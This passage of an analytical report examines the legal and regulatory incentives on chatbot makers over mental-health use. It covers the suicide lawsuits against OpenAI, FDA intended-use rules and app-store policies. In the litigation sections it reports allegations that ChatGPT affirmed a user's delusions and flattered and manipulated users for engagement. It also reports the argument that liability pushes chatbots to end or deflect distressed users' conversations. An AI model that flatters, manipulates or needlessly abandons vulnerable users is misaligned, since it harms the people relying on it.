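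The San Francisco proceeding began with 13 cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), or 12, according to National Law Review. Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share. The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) therefore decided how the suits would be managed and did not rule on whether anyone was at fault. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' legal team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

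By 1 December there were 33 suits, and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT was a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI could win that argument and still face a trial. In 2023, a California court hearing similar claims against social-media companies dismissed the product-liability claims but let the negligence claims proceed.

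In *Lyons*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his mother was trying to kill him. Federal judge Richard Seeborg only refused to dismiss or pause the case while a state court heard a related one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, sued Google over what he called a "coached suicide". Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

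State governments joined the litigation in June 2026, when Florida sued OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement.

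Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for children. The state wants stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion. With roughly 4.3 million residents, Oregon is asking for more than $470 per resident, about 11 times what OpenAI earns in a year from an average user. Plaintiffs choose the sums they ask for, so the claim is a poor forecast of what OpenAI will pay.

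Almost all of these suits concern children, suicide, violence or psychosis. Few involve an adult who talked to ChatGPT about ordinary anxiety for a year and got no better. Such a person's loss may be real, but it would be hard to prove, and the damages would be too small to attract a lawyer.

### How many claims would cancel the gain

Whether these suits could change a company's decision depends on how they compare with what it earns by letting the use continue. The number of paid claims a year that would cancel the gain is

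revenue kept × profit margin ÷ (cost per paid claim × share of claims avoided by refusing)

The last term accounts for lawsuits that refusal wouldn't prevent. A family could still sue if the chatbot turned away a suicidal user or if the company's filter missed a conversation.

The table uses the earlier illustration, in which 10% of OpenAI's users seek emotional support and some of them would leave if the company refused to provide it. It also assumes that half of the revenue OpenAI keeps by not refusing is profit, and that refusing would avoid every claim the company would otherwise pay. It leaves out insurance.

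| Supported users who would leave if refused | Revenue kept per year | Profit kept per year | Claims at $1 million each | Claims at $5 million each | Claims at $20 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 million | $25 million | 25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 5% | $250 million | $125 million | 125 | 25 | 6.25 |
| 20% | $1 billion | $500 million | 500 | 100 | 25 |

In the middle row, 25 paid claims of $5 million each would cancel the year's gain. If refusal would prevent only half the claims, it would take 50 for the savings to match that gain. OpenAI already faces 33 coordinated suits, but they arose over more than one year. If half of them ended in payments of $5 million each, the total would be about $83 million, less than one year's profit from these users.

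If Oregon won the full sum it seeks, the award would cancel about 16 years of that profit. Even a tenth of the sum would exceed the year's profit. Nine other states are also suing. On these assumptions, OpenAI can afford the families' suits, but large state penalties might make this use unprofitable.

Ten percent of 1.2 billion users is 120 million people, so 25 claims a year is one for every 4.8 million of them. Liability therefore gives a company a strong incentive to prevent extremely rare disasters and almost none to help everyone else get better. OpenAI has improved ChatGPT's responses to sudden crises most, which fits this incentive, though bad publicity would also encourage it.

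### What the tests suggest about feasible care

Plaintiffs who claim that a design was defective or a company careless need evidence that the company could have done better, and tests of how chatbots respond to crises provide some. RAND researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and published the results in August 2025. None of the chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions, but they handled the intermediate ones inconsistently, and Gemini often declined even to give basic statistics. By then, companies could evidently make chatbots refuse obviously dangerous requests, but the chatbots still had trouble judging less obvious ones.

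These were single questions, but the Raines' allegations concern conversations that went on for months. Performance over long conversations is harder to test, and the evidence that adequate care was feasible is weakest there. When Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists tested GPT-5 in October 2025, it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. GPT-5's score on OpenAI's own mental-health test rose steeply within about two months, which suggests that the company could have made large improvements sooner. But a technique that worked in October 2025 might not have been available to the engineers who released GPT-4o in May 2024.

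National Law Review points to another difficulty. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, so an expert can often find the faulty instruction and propose a better one. But nobody writes a chatbot's replies in advance, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that AI developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. So it may be impossible to say which part of GPT-4o made it agree with a particular user.

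But a plaintiff may not need to know that, because she can point to a decision about training or release, such as OpenAI's release of a sycophantic update in April 2025. Anyone harmed in the days before OpenAI withdrew the update can easily identify a safer design, because OpenAI had been running it a week earlier. This would not help someone harmed before the update or after its withdrawal, because the restored version was also too sycophantic.

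### What knowledge costs

Knowing about the risks to users helps a company prevent harm but also makes lawsuits harder to defend. Negligence depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Failure to warn depends on what the company knew or should have known, which Seeborg, in the Soelberg case, called "actual or constructive" knowledge. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning helps it decide where to spend money on safety, but it would also help a plaintiff prove that the company knew suicidal people were using ChatGPT.

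*Garcia* shows that a company's caution can be used as evidence against it. In 2021 some Google employees raised concerns that people would read too much meaning into language models' output, and Google decided not to launch the technology that its developers later took to Character.AI. Conway held that the employees' concerns could support an inference that Google had "actual knowledge" of a defective product. Goldman objects that the court couldn't, at that stage, consider what either company had since done to fix the problem. That objection is sound, and later evidence might have changed the result. But the ruling still gives company lawyers a reason to tell staff to put less in writing.

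The effect on a company's incentives depends on this product:

expected liability = harmful incidents × chance that each leads to payment × size of payment

Suppose a company that doesn't measure users' distress has 20 serious incidents a year, each with a 20% chance of leading to a $5 million payment. Its expected liability is $20 million. If it starts measuring distress, it prevents 8 of the incidents, but its own records raise the chance of payment in the other 12 to 50%. Its expected liability rises to $30 million, even though fewer people are hurt. The company would have to prevent 12 of the 20 incidents to keep its expected liability at $20 million.

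Now suppose that courts treat a failure to look for harm as carelessness, so the chance of payment is 50% either way. The company that doesn't measure harm now expects to pay $50 million, while the one that does still expects to pay $30 million. These numbers are also invented, but in general, ignorance reduces a company's expected liability only if courts accept it as an excuse.

A company can no longer plausibly claim not to know that distressed people use its chatbot, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published counts. It can more plausibly claim that it didn't know about a particular person, which is the core of OpenAI's argument about the Florida State gunman. That claim is much weaker if a classifier flagged the person's messages, and weaker still if an employee read them. Trusted Contact, which uses human reviewers to decide whether to notify a user's friend or relative, may save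 lives while also creating a record of the times a reviewer saw a warning and decided to do nothing.

A California stalking case shows how quickly such records can matter. In April 2026, a woman told the court that she was in danger from her ex-boyfriend, a ChatGPT user. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI said it had suspended his account when it first learned of the situation, while her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. In an interim order, the judge kept the account blocked and told the company to give her lawyers his chat logs. If the case goes further, those logs and the company's internal messages will help show who is right.

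Under US evidence law, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety improvement that a company made after an injury to prove that the company had been careless. Without this rule, OpenAI would have less reason to make ChatGPT safer, because each improvement could be used as evidence that it had been careless with the previous version. But the rule doesn't necessarily cover the internal tests that led to the improvement. The California Supreme Court also held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. If ChatGPT counts as a product in California, the families may be able to use its later safeguards as evidence that a safer design had been feasible.

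No public evidence shows that a chatbot company has avoided measuring users' distress for legal reasons, and OpenAI has acted against the legal incentive to do so at least once. It published its estimates of how many users were in crisis two months after the Raines sued, when a company concerned only with its legal defense would have kept them private.

States now use OpenAI's alleged knowledge against it. The eight coordinated suits rely partly on whistleblowers to argue that the company should have known about the dangers, and Rayfield alleges in the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI "knows that ChatGPT is harming children". These claims may discourage rivals from publishing estimates like OpenAI's.

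### Whether more liability would make chatbots worse

Jess Miers, a law professor, and Ray Yeh, a law student, argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that holding companies liable could harm the people it is meant to protect. They start with people who are struggling but not in crisis. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental-health condition never seek help. Some are ashamed, some could lose their jobs (pilots, for example), and some fear that a crisis line will send the police. A chatbot lets them talk without those risks. In a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 said that it had helped them avoid suicide.

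A company can't prevent every suicide, so if it can be sued over any conversation that someone later links to a death, it will choose whatever response looks safest to a court. It will end the chat or give out the 988 crisis line's number, even if the user hasn't mentioned suicide. Miers and Yeh argue that both responses can make people feel ashamed or hopeless, and that users who already know about the hotline find them frustrating. They contrast these responses with Question, Persuade, Refer, a suicide-prevention method in which the helper builds trust before suggesting where to get help.

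They also expect liability to discourage companies from working on better detection, because anything related to suicide becomes a legal risk. They cite social media as a precedent, saying that the large platforms responded to regulatory pressure by hiding or banning discussion of suicide, which pushed people into places with less oversight. They favor funding research and considering a liability shield similar to Section 230 instead.

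The lawsuits give this argument some support. Habib's family objects, among other things, that ChatGPT did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts. To avoid such a claim, a company could end every conversation of that kind. And because the law rarely requires anyone to rescue a stranger, a user the chatbot turned away would probably have a weaker case than one it tried and failed to help. In the earlier example with invented payoffs, refusal likewise became the company's best choice when liability tripled.

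But Miers and Yeh overstate how easily a company becomes liable. A link between a conversation and a death is enough to start a lawsuit, but to win, the plaintiff must prove causation and usually a defect or a lack of care. Their worry remains partly valid because being sued is expensive even for a company that wins, but it applies more to the cost of defending against weak claims than to liability itself.

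Hotline messages also provide less legal protection than the argument assumes. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, and his parents sued anyway. Gavalas's father sued Google despite Gemini's referrals. Miers and Yeh concede that blunt responses would still leave companies open to blame, but they don't consider what follows from this. If hotline messages don't prevent lawsuits, a company has less reason to rely on them and more reason to find out what prevents deaths.

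OpenAI's response to the Raines' lawsuit is the closest thing to a test, and it doesn't fit the prediction well. The company rerouted sensitive conversations and retrained its models, but ChatGPT kept talking to people about their feelings. Some users found the rerouting cold, which is a mild version of what Miers and Yeh fear. Press coverage and competition also influenced OpenAI during that period, and no court has yet ordered it to pay a large sum, so it might react differently after losing a trial.

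The basic case for liability, as Epstein Becker Green puts it, is that it may be necessary to hold responsible those who can address the risks. OpenAI, unlike a user, can test how a chatbot behaves over a three-month conversation. A complete shield from liability would remove the financial reward for doing so, apart from any gain in reputation. The evidence of benefit that Miers and Yeh cite is also too weak to justify removing that incentive. It consists largely of users' own reports, including the first American survey of young people, which offered answer options that favoured the chatbots.

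The disagreement depends largely on whether courts can tell a careful reply that failed from a careless one. If juries look only at the death, a company gains little from improving its chatbot's replies, and ending the chat may well be its safest choice. If they also look at how the company tested the chatbot and used the results, it has a reason to pay for good evidence of care. The first trial of one of the San Francisco cases would give companies some idea of which approach to expect from juries. The families are still finding out whether they can hold OpenAI legally responsible at all, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December.

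## Intended use: why regulated digital therapeutics face other incentives

A digital therapeutic is software that claims to treat a condition, and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. A company that wants to sell one for depression must first satisfy the FDA that it works and is reasonably safe. OpenAI has never had to run a clinical trial of ChatGPT, although ChatGPT probably reaches far more depressed people than all the digital therapeutics on the market combined. The families suing OpenAI have to show that its chatbot was at fault after someone has already died.

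### How a claim makes software a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing a disease. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) describes how the agency applies this definition to software. In practice there are four questions:

1. What does the maker intend the software to do? The main evidence is what the company claims on the label, in its advertising and in the app itself.
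2. Has Congress excluded it? Since 2016, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle has not counted as a device, provided that it is unrelated to any disease.
3. If it is a device, is the risk so low that the FDA will leave it alone? One of the agency's examples is an app that gives people with diagnosed anxiety or depression a coping technique each day.
4. If not, how risky is it? The answer decides which review the company must pass before selling it.

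The same AI can be a medical device or not, depending on what it is for, according to AgencyIQ's *What does the advent of generative AI mean*. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that he hasn't left his bed since Tuesday and has ruined everything. The chatbot asks what evidence he has for and against that thought, then suggests that he take a shower and text one friend. These techniques are standard in cognitive behavioural therapy. A company that sells the chatbot as a treatment for major depression is selling a medical device and needs the FDA's permission. If OpenAI sells it as an assistant for almost any task, it probably isn't a medical device and doesn't need that permission. The reply is the same in both cases, and so is the danger if the man is suicidal and the chatbot misses it.

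The intended-use rule keeps ordinary products from being regulated as medical ones. A shop can sell peppermint tea without a clinical trial, but not if it markets the tea as a cure for bowel disease. If use alone made a product a medical device, novels and running shoes would need clearance, because people use them to cope with depression.

However, the FDA's regulation on intended use lets the agency consider more than advertising, including a product's design and whether the company knows that people use it for unadvertised purposes. OpenAI has published counts of its distressed users and trained ChatGPT to respond to them. The FDA could therefore argue that OpenAI now intends ChatGPT to be used for therapy, though the agency does not appear to have done so. The case would be hard to win, because OpenAI also knows that people ask ChatGPT about their cars and taxes, and it can say that it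 trained the model to keep distressed users safe, not to treat them.

### What the wellness category exempts

Companies that want to sell mental-health support without clearance usually describe it as wellness. The FDA said in *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, that it did not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they were devices. A company can claim that its app helps people relax, sleep or manage stress. It can also mention an illness, if it claims only that healthy choices may help people live well with it. So a company may advertise that tracking sleep and exercise "may help living well with anxiety", but not that its app "helps treat an anxiety disorder". Avoiding the second claim can let the company skip a clinical trial. Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) notes that going straight to market can significantly affect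 a product's cost and launch date.

The product must also be low risk, meaning it doesn't pierce the skin, isn't an implant and uses no technology that could endanger people without specific controls. The FDA's examples of products that fail this test include sunlamps, lasers and a brain stimulator. None of its nine worked examples of wellness products is a chatbot. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user could endanger him, but the guidance doesn't settle whether that makes a chatbot too risky for the category.

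A company can't always avoid regulation by choosing its words carefully, either. Under the guidance, a product falls outside the category if its functionality includes treatment guidance, however the company advertises it. That sentence appears in a passage mainly about wearable sensors, but its wording is general. Read strictly, it would exclude a "stress" app whose chatbot tells a user that she has depression and plans her recovery.

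The wellness category matters more to companies such as Slingshot, the maker of Ash, than to OpenAI, because a general-purpose assistant may not meet the definition of a medical device and so may not need an exemption. At the FDA's November 2025 advisory meeting, Slingshot's Thomas Hull asked the committee to affirm that generative wellness products can remain low risk under existing guidance. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, told the same meeting that the line between wellness and treatment was flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

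### What clearance demands

Most companies seeking clearance use the 510(k) process, in which they show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing similar exists, the company can ask the FDA to create a new category through a De Novo request. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding review.

In the 2025 fiscal year, FDA's standard fee was $24,335 for a 510(k) and $162,235 for a De Novo request, but the required evidence costs far more. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), existing rules for digital therapeutics require well-controlled clinical trials, software validation and hazard analysis. A company with a cleared product must also run a quality system and report serious injuries.

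By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices, none of which used AI, while tens of thousands of mental-health apps were on sale. The gap suggests that few companies consider clearance worth its cost, although many of those apps are mood diaries that no one would submit to the FDA.

In March 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, which the Japanese drug company Otsuka developed with Click Therapeutics, as a prescription treatment for the symptoms of major depression. Doctors can prescribe it to adults aged 22 and over who already take antidepressants. It is a six-week programme of short therapy lessons and memory exercises using faces that show emotions, which is very different from an open conversation with ChatGPT.

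Click has since obtained 510(k) clearance for Motivista, which treats the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista*). It too is a prescription product, for use alongside a clinician's care. A company with clearance can promote its product as a treatment, but only for the condition and patients the clearance covers.

### The Therabot trial

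The Therabot trial is an example of the evidence that makers of general-purpose assistants don't have to produce. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues published it in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 American adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

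After four weeks, average scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) gives the trial the top evidence rating of the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine.

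That rating seems generous, because Therabot was compared with a waiting list. The waiting-list scores suggest that about 40% of the improvement among Therabot users would have happened anyway. Some of the rest may have come from users expecting a new chatbot to help, whereas people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing. A trial against a placebo app or ordinary therapy would be a harder test.

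The trial tested human supervision as well as software. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, told the FDA's advisers that his team monitored every message in near real time and intervened clinically when necessary. Nobody could do this for all of ChatGPT's users. His team had first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but these models gave unsafe or ineffective replies. Experts then wrote the training material themselves.

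OpenAI could easily afford a trial of this size, but either a good or a bad result could cause it problems. If the trial found that ChatGPT relieved depression, OpenAI could use the result to improve ChatGPT, but advertising it would be a treatment claim and could make ChatGPT a medical device. If the trial found no benefit, or harm, the families' lawyers would want to see the results. There is no evidence that the company has avoided a trial for this reason, but its published mental-health tests measure the quality of replies, not whether users recover.

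### How the incentives compare

| | Digital therapeutic | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | Usually a controlled trial | None about users' symptoms |
| Time to market | Trial, then FDA review | When the company decides |
| Changing the model | Within an agreed plan, or after a new submission | At any time |
| Who pays | Insurers, health systems or patients | Subscribers, businesses and advertisers |
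| What success earns | Prescriptions and the right to claim a treatment effect | Users who stay |
| Cost of a false treatment claim | FDA or consumer-protection action, and possibly the product | Low while the company makes no such claim |

#### Time and updates

The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days and a De Novo request within 150, not counting the time it waits for the company's answers. The clinical trial adds much more time. If a company spends two years recruiting patients, treating them and analysing the results, the language model it is testing will be two years old by the end.

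Once the FDA has cleared a device, a significant change can require another submission. To reduce this burden, the FDA lets companies file a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. Such a plan suits a small adjustment to a model that reads X-rays, but it works less well for a language model because retraining can alter the replies in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

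OpenAI has no such restriction. An FDA review might have stopped ChatGPT's sycophantic update in April 2025, but it might also have delayed the improvements to the chatbot's crisis responses later that year.

Companies that build a therapy chatbot on someone else's model also face the risk that the supplier could replace the model just as they finish testing it in a trial. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA expects the maker of the finished device to evaluate it, and is asking how such makers should detect changes to the underlying model.

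Woebot, whose chatbot mostly used scripted replies, closed its app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the FDA's requirements and said that AI was moving faster than the regulators, according to a STAT news story cited in Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025). Her explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Woebot had offered its app for years without clearance, so the FDA did not force it off the market, but the agency's rules made it difficult to replace the scripts with a language model and then sell the result as a treatment. By 2025 Woebot also had to compete with ChatGPT, which was free and could talk about anything.

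#### Payment

A digital therapeutics company can win FDA authorisation for its products and still fail, as Pear Therapeutics did. In 2017 the FDA authorised Pear's app reSET, a prescription treatment for addiction to drugs other than opioids, and it later authorised two more of the company's apps, for opioid addiction and insomnia. The deal that took Pear public in December 2021 valued it at about $1.6 billion. Pear filed for bankruptcy on 7 April 2023, and the sale of its assets raised about $6 million. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, said that such products worked and that clinicians would readily prescribe them, but that insurers could still refuse to pay.

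The arithmetic of a prescription app explains how this can happen:

revenue per prescription = price × share of prescriptions that patients start × share of those that insurers pay for

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a course of treatment costs $500, patients start half the courses that doctors prescribe, and insurers pay for 40% of the courses started. The company earns an average of $100 per prescription, so it needs 500,000 prescriptions to recover $50 million spent on development and trials. If insurers paid for every course started, it would need 200,000. OpenAI doesn't have this gap between use and payment, because it charges subscribers whether or not an insurer approves.

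Pear also paid for regulatory work that benefits later companies. The FDA created a category for computerised behavioural therapy in response to Pear's 2017 request, and later companies can use it to seek 510(k) clearance without requesting a new category. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, now uses the same category to decide which products to cover, but it started too late to help Pear.

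Since 1 January 2025, clinicians have been able to bill Medicare for digital mental-health treatment under three codes:

| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| G0552 | Supplying the device and getting the patient started |
| G0553 | The first 20 minutes of managing the treatment in a month |
| G0554 | Each further 20 minutes that month |

Clinicians can bill Medicare under these codes only for devices that the FDA has authorised and that they supply as part of a patient's treatment, so they cannot bill for a patient's conversations with ChatGPT. Medicare extended the codes to devices for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in 2026. It has set no national price for G0552 and leaves the amount to regional contractors, so a clinician may not know in advance whether the payment will cover the cost of the software.

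Private insurers are also cautious. Bradley Karlin, of the federal health research agency ARPA-H, told the FDA's advisers that insurers tend to favour cleared prescription products and don't yet cover standalone conversational tools. They want evidence from ordinary use as well as trials, and they worry that generative chatbots will hold people's attention without making them better. An insurer has a reason to check whether a patient recovered, because her recovery may reduce what it spends on her later care. An advertiser doesn't care whether a ChatGPT user recovers, and a subscriber can't easily judge her own recovery.

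Savings are probably the biggest advantage of the regulated model for patients. Caroline Pearson, of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, reported that prescription digital therapeutics and self-guided tools generally produced net savings for those who paid for them. Her institute's reviews included many studies that used waiting lists or inactive controls, a choice that John Torous, a member of the FDA's committee, questioned. Some of the savings may therefore be smaller than they look.

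#### False claims

Selling a treatment without the required clearance can lead to a warning letter, a seizure or a court order to stop. The Federal Trade Commission can also take action against companies that exaggerate what their products do. In 2016 Lumos Labs, the maker of the brain-training app Lumosity, paid $2 million to settle charges that it had deceived customers by claiming its games could protect against memory loss and dementia.

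OpenAI avoids most of this risk by not claiming that ChatGPT treats anything. It can still face legal trouble over other claims, as the state lawsuits about ChatGPT's safety show. But a claim that the chatbot offers a "supportive space" is much harder to disprove than a claim that it reduces symptoms by six points.

### What the FDA has done since November 2025

The FDA held its fullest public discussion of generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025, at a meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee. The chairperson, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative tools. But William Agnew, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Desmond Ong, of the University of Texas at Austin, described the unregulated use of general-purpose models for support and presented evidence that these models can reinforce delusions.

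The FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical language model that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members thought it could widen access, but they wanted trials with stronger comparisons than a waiting list, measures of patients' functioning as well as their symptoms, and a count of the emergencies it missed. The agency then changed the scenario, removing one safeguard at a time. Members considered the product riskier if people with a diagnosis could buy it without a prescription, and riskier still if it made the diagnosis itself. They judged the risk highest for a product that diagnosed and treated several mood-related conditions in people no clinician had assessed.

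That last version resembles what some people already do with ChatGPT. A woman with no diagnosis can ask it what is wrong with her, accept its suggestion that she may be depressed, and follow its advice for months. The committee wanted a very high standard of evidence for that version, including long-term research and ways to hand patients to a human. OpenAI doesn't tell people to rely on ChatGPT for a diagnosis, but those who do face much the same risks.

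The wellness guidance followed in January. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative medical devices (FDA, 2026). It proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong answer. It also suggests a "competency-based assessment" inspired by how examinations and supervision test doctors, MedTech Dive reported in September. This would make approving a chatbot for clinical use slightly more like licensing a therapist.

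None of this is binding. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Covington points out that it doesn't explain which generative functions count as devices, and says formal policy may be months or years away. The comment period closed on 19 October with more than 500 responses, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA has listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental-health devices as "under construction".

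As of 20 November 2026, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental-health care, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from GAO, the audit office that works for Congress. Two companies have advertised that the FDA gave their chatbots a designation that speeds up review, but the designation doesn't guarantee authorisation.

The FDA is also testing a cheaper route, the TEMPO pilot, which lets selected companies collect data from real patients without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. If the pilot works, a company could earn money while gathering evidence, which neither Pear nor Woebot could do on these terms.

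The FDA does not appear to have taken public action against any maker of a general-purpose assistant over therapeutic use. MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as currently outside the agency's purview. OpenAI therefore has little reason to expect the FDA to treat ChatGPT as a medical device soon, though the agency has not promised that it won't.

### Intended purpose in Britain and the EU

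British and European regulators both start from a medical device's "intended purpose". In Britain, this defines what the device is for and what its approval covers, according to the *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from a government programme that tests how to regulate medical AI. The report warns that an AI device may be able to do more than its maker validated it for. For instance, a chatbot approved for mild anxiety will probably also answer questions about psychosis.

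EU law defines a product's intended purpose by what its maker says in the label, instructions and promotional material. The preamble to the EU's Medical Device Regulation states that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in health care. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the regulation's requirement to state an intended use conflicts with the practice of building a general model first and finding medical tasks for it later. It proposes that companies start with particular users and hazards and work back to the model. That would help a company building a medical chatbot, but it wouldn't oblige OpenAI to describe ChatGPT as one.

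Moving to Europe would not remove the difference between the two kinds of product. When Slingshot withdrew Ash from the UK, some of its users moved to general-purpose assistants, which make no medical claims.

### Whether regulation favours the least accountable product

Critics of this system argue that it punishes the companies that try hardest to prove their products work. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* quotes a *New York Times* article which concluded that most companies must choose between seeking FDA approval "and staying relevant". Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because nobody wanted to go first.

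A treatment claim lets a company approach doctors and insurers, and gives patients a reason to trust the product. OpenAI gets none of these benefits from ChatGPT's therapeutic use, so it seems fair that it also avoids the cost of making such a claim. Unlike the buyer of a product cleared for depression, a depressed man who opens ChatGPT has not been told that it treats his condition.

In practice, a treatment claim has been worth less than this reply assumes. Pear had clearance but still couldn't get enough insurers to pay, and Medicare's codes are recent and set no fixed price for the software. Users also don't seem to need a treatment claim before they confide in a chatbot that is instant and cheap. A start-up with a cleared product must therefore persuade people to get a prescription for something that seems similar to what they already have on their phones.

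Large companies have reasons besides regulation to stay away from treatment. The psychiatrist Allen Frances and his co-author argue in Psychiatric Times that these companies haven't built specialised therapy chatbots because the psychiatric market is relatively small and treating patients might increase their liability. Both reasons would remain if the FDA made clearance free. Frances and his co-author also think start-ups' chatbots lose because they are less fluent, a disadvantage that regulation didn't cause.

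Whether ChatGPT is the "least accountable" product depends on whether accountability is measured before or after release. OpenAI doesn't have to prove anything to the FDA before a release, but it faces dozens of lawsuits over what happens afterwards. FDA authorisation could even protect a company from some claims. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, warned the FDA's advisers that companies might use an authorisation as a defence when patients were harmed. His concern applies mainly to premarket approval, which the Supreme Court has held blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. The 510(k) route generally doesn't offer that protection.

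The critics are right that, before a product goes on sale, the rules demand the most evidence from companies that openly state what their product is for. Their suggestion that lighter rules for digital therapeutics would fix this is less convincing. Cheaper clearance would help future products like Woebot, but it would not give OpenAI a reason to find out whether people who confide in ChatGPT get better. OpenAI would have that reason only if it benefited from good results or lost something by not measuring them.

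## App-store rules and who they bind

Apple and Google control which apps most people can install on their phones, so they could demand evidence about ChatGPT that the FDA doesn't. Both companies have rules on medical claims, health data and chatbots. Most of these rules depend on what a developer says about its app, which category it picks or what features it offers, and very few depend on how people use the app.

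### Apple's rules

Under its *App Review Guidelines*, Apple may more closely review medical apps that could give inaccurate information or "could be used for diagnosing or treating patients". Developers must disclose the data and methods behind any claim that their app measures health accurately. Apps should remind users to check with a doctor before making medical decisions, and developers with regulatory clearance should send Apple a link to the documents. Because the rule covers "medical apps", a developer that never calls its app medical can argue that the rule doesn't apply, although the words "could be used" suggest a test based on how people use the app.

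Another guideline lets Apple reject an app that "behaves in a way that risks physical harm". This seems to cover a chatbot that encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, whatever its listing says. Apple's examples are mostly about other things, such as drug-dosage calculators and dangerous dares.

Apple also bars developers from using data gathered in a health or fitness context for advertising. The rule clearly covers records from HealthKit, Apple's system for sharing health data between apps. It is less clear whether the rule covers what someone types about their depression into an app that isn't marketed as a health app.

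Since 2026, Apple has also required some developers to declare whether their app is a regulated medical device, according to MacRumors' *Apple Requires App Developers to Declare Regulated Medical Device Status* (March 2026). The rule applies in the United States, Britain and the European Economic Area. According to Apple's *Declare regulated medical device status*, a developer must answer if it lists the app under Health & Fitness or Medical, or if it has told Apple that the app contains "frequent" medical or treatment information. Most developers can answer "No".

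### Google's rules

Google's rules cover more apps, because *Health Content and Services* applies to any app that offers "health-related features or information as part of its functionality". If the app is a regulated device, the developer must prove its approval on request. If not, the description must state that the app is not a medical device and doesn't diagnose or treat anything. Either way, the app must remind users to consult a professional. Google also bans misleading or potentially harmful health functions.

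Every developer on Google Play must also fill in a health declaration, even if their app has no health features. The options in Google's *Provide information for the Health apps declaration form* include stress management and "Mental and Behavioral Health", which covers tools for mental-health support. A broad reading of that category includes ChatGPT, which OpenAI has called a supportive space for processing feelings. But the declaration is about the health features an app offers, so OpenAI could declare that ChatGPT offers health information and leave the mental-health box empty. OpenAI's answers don't appear to be public.

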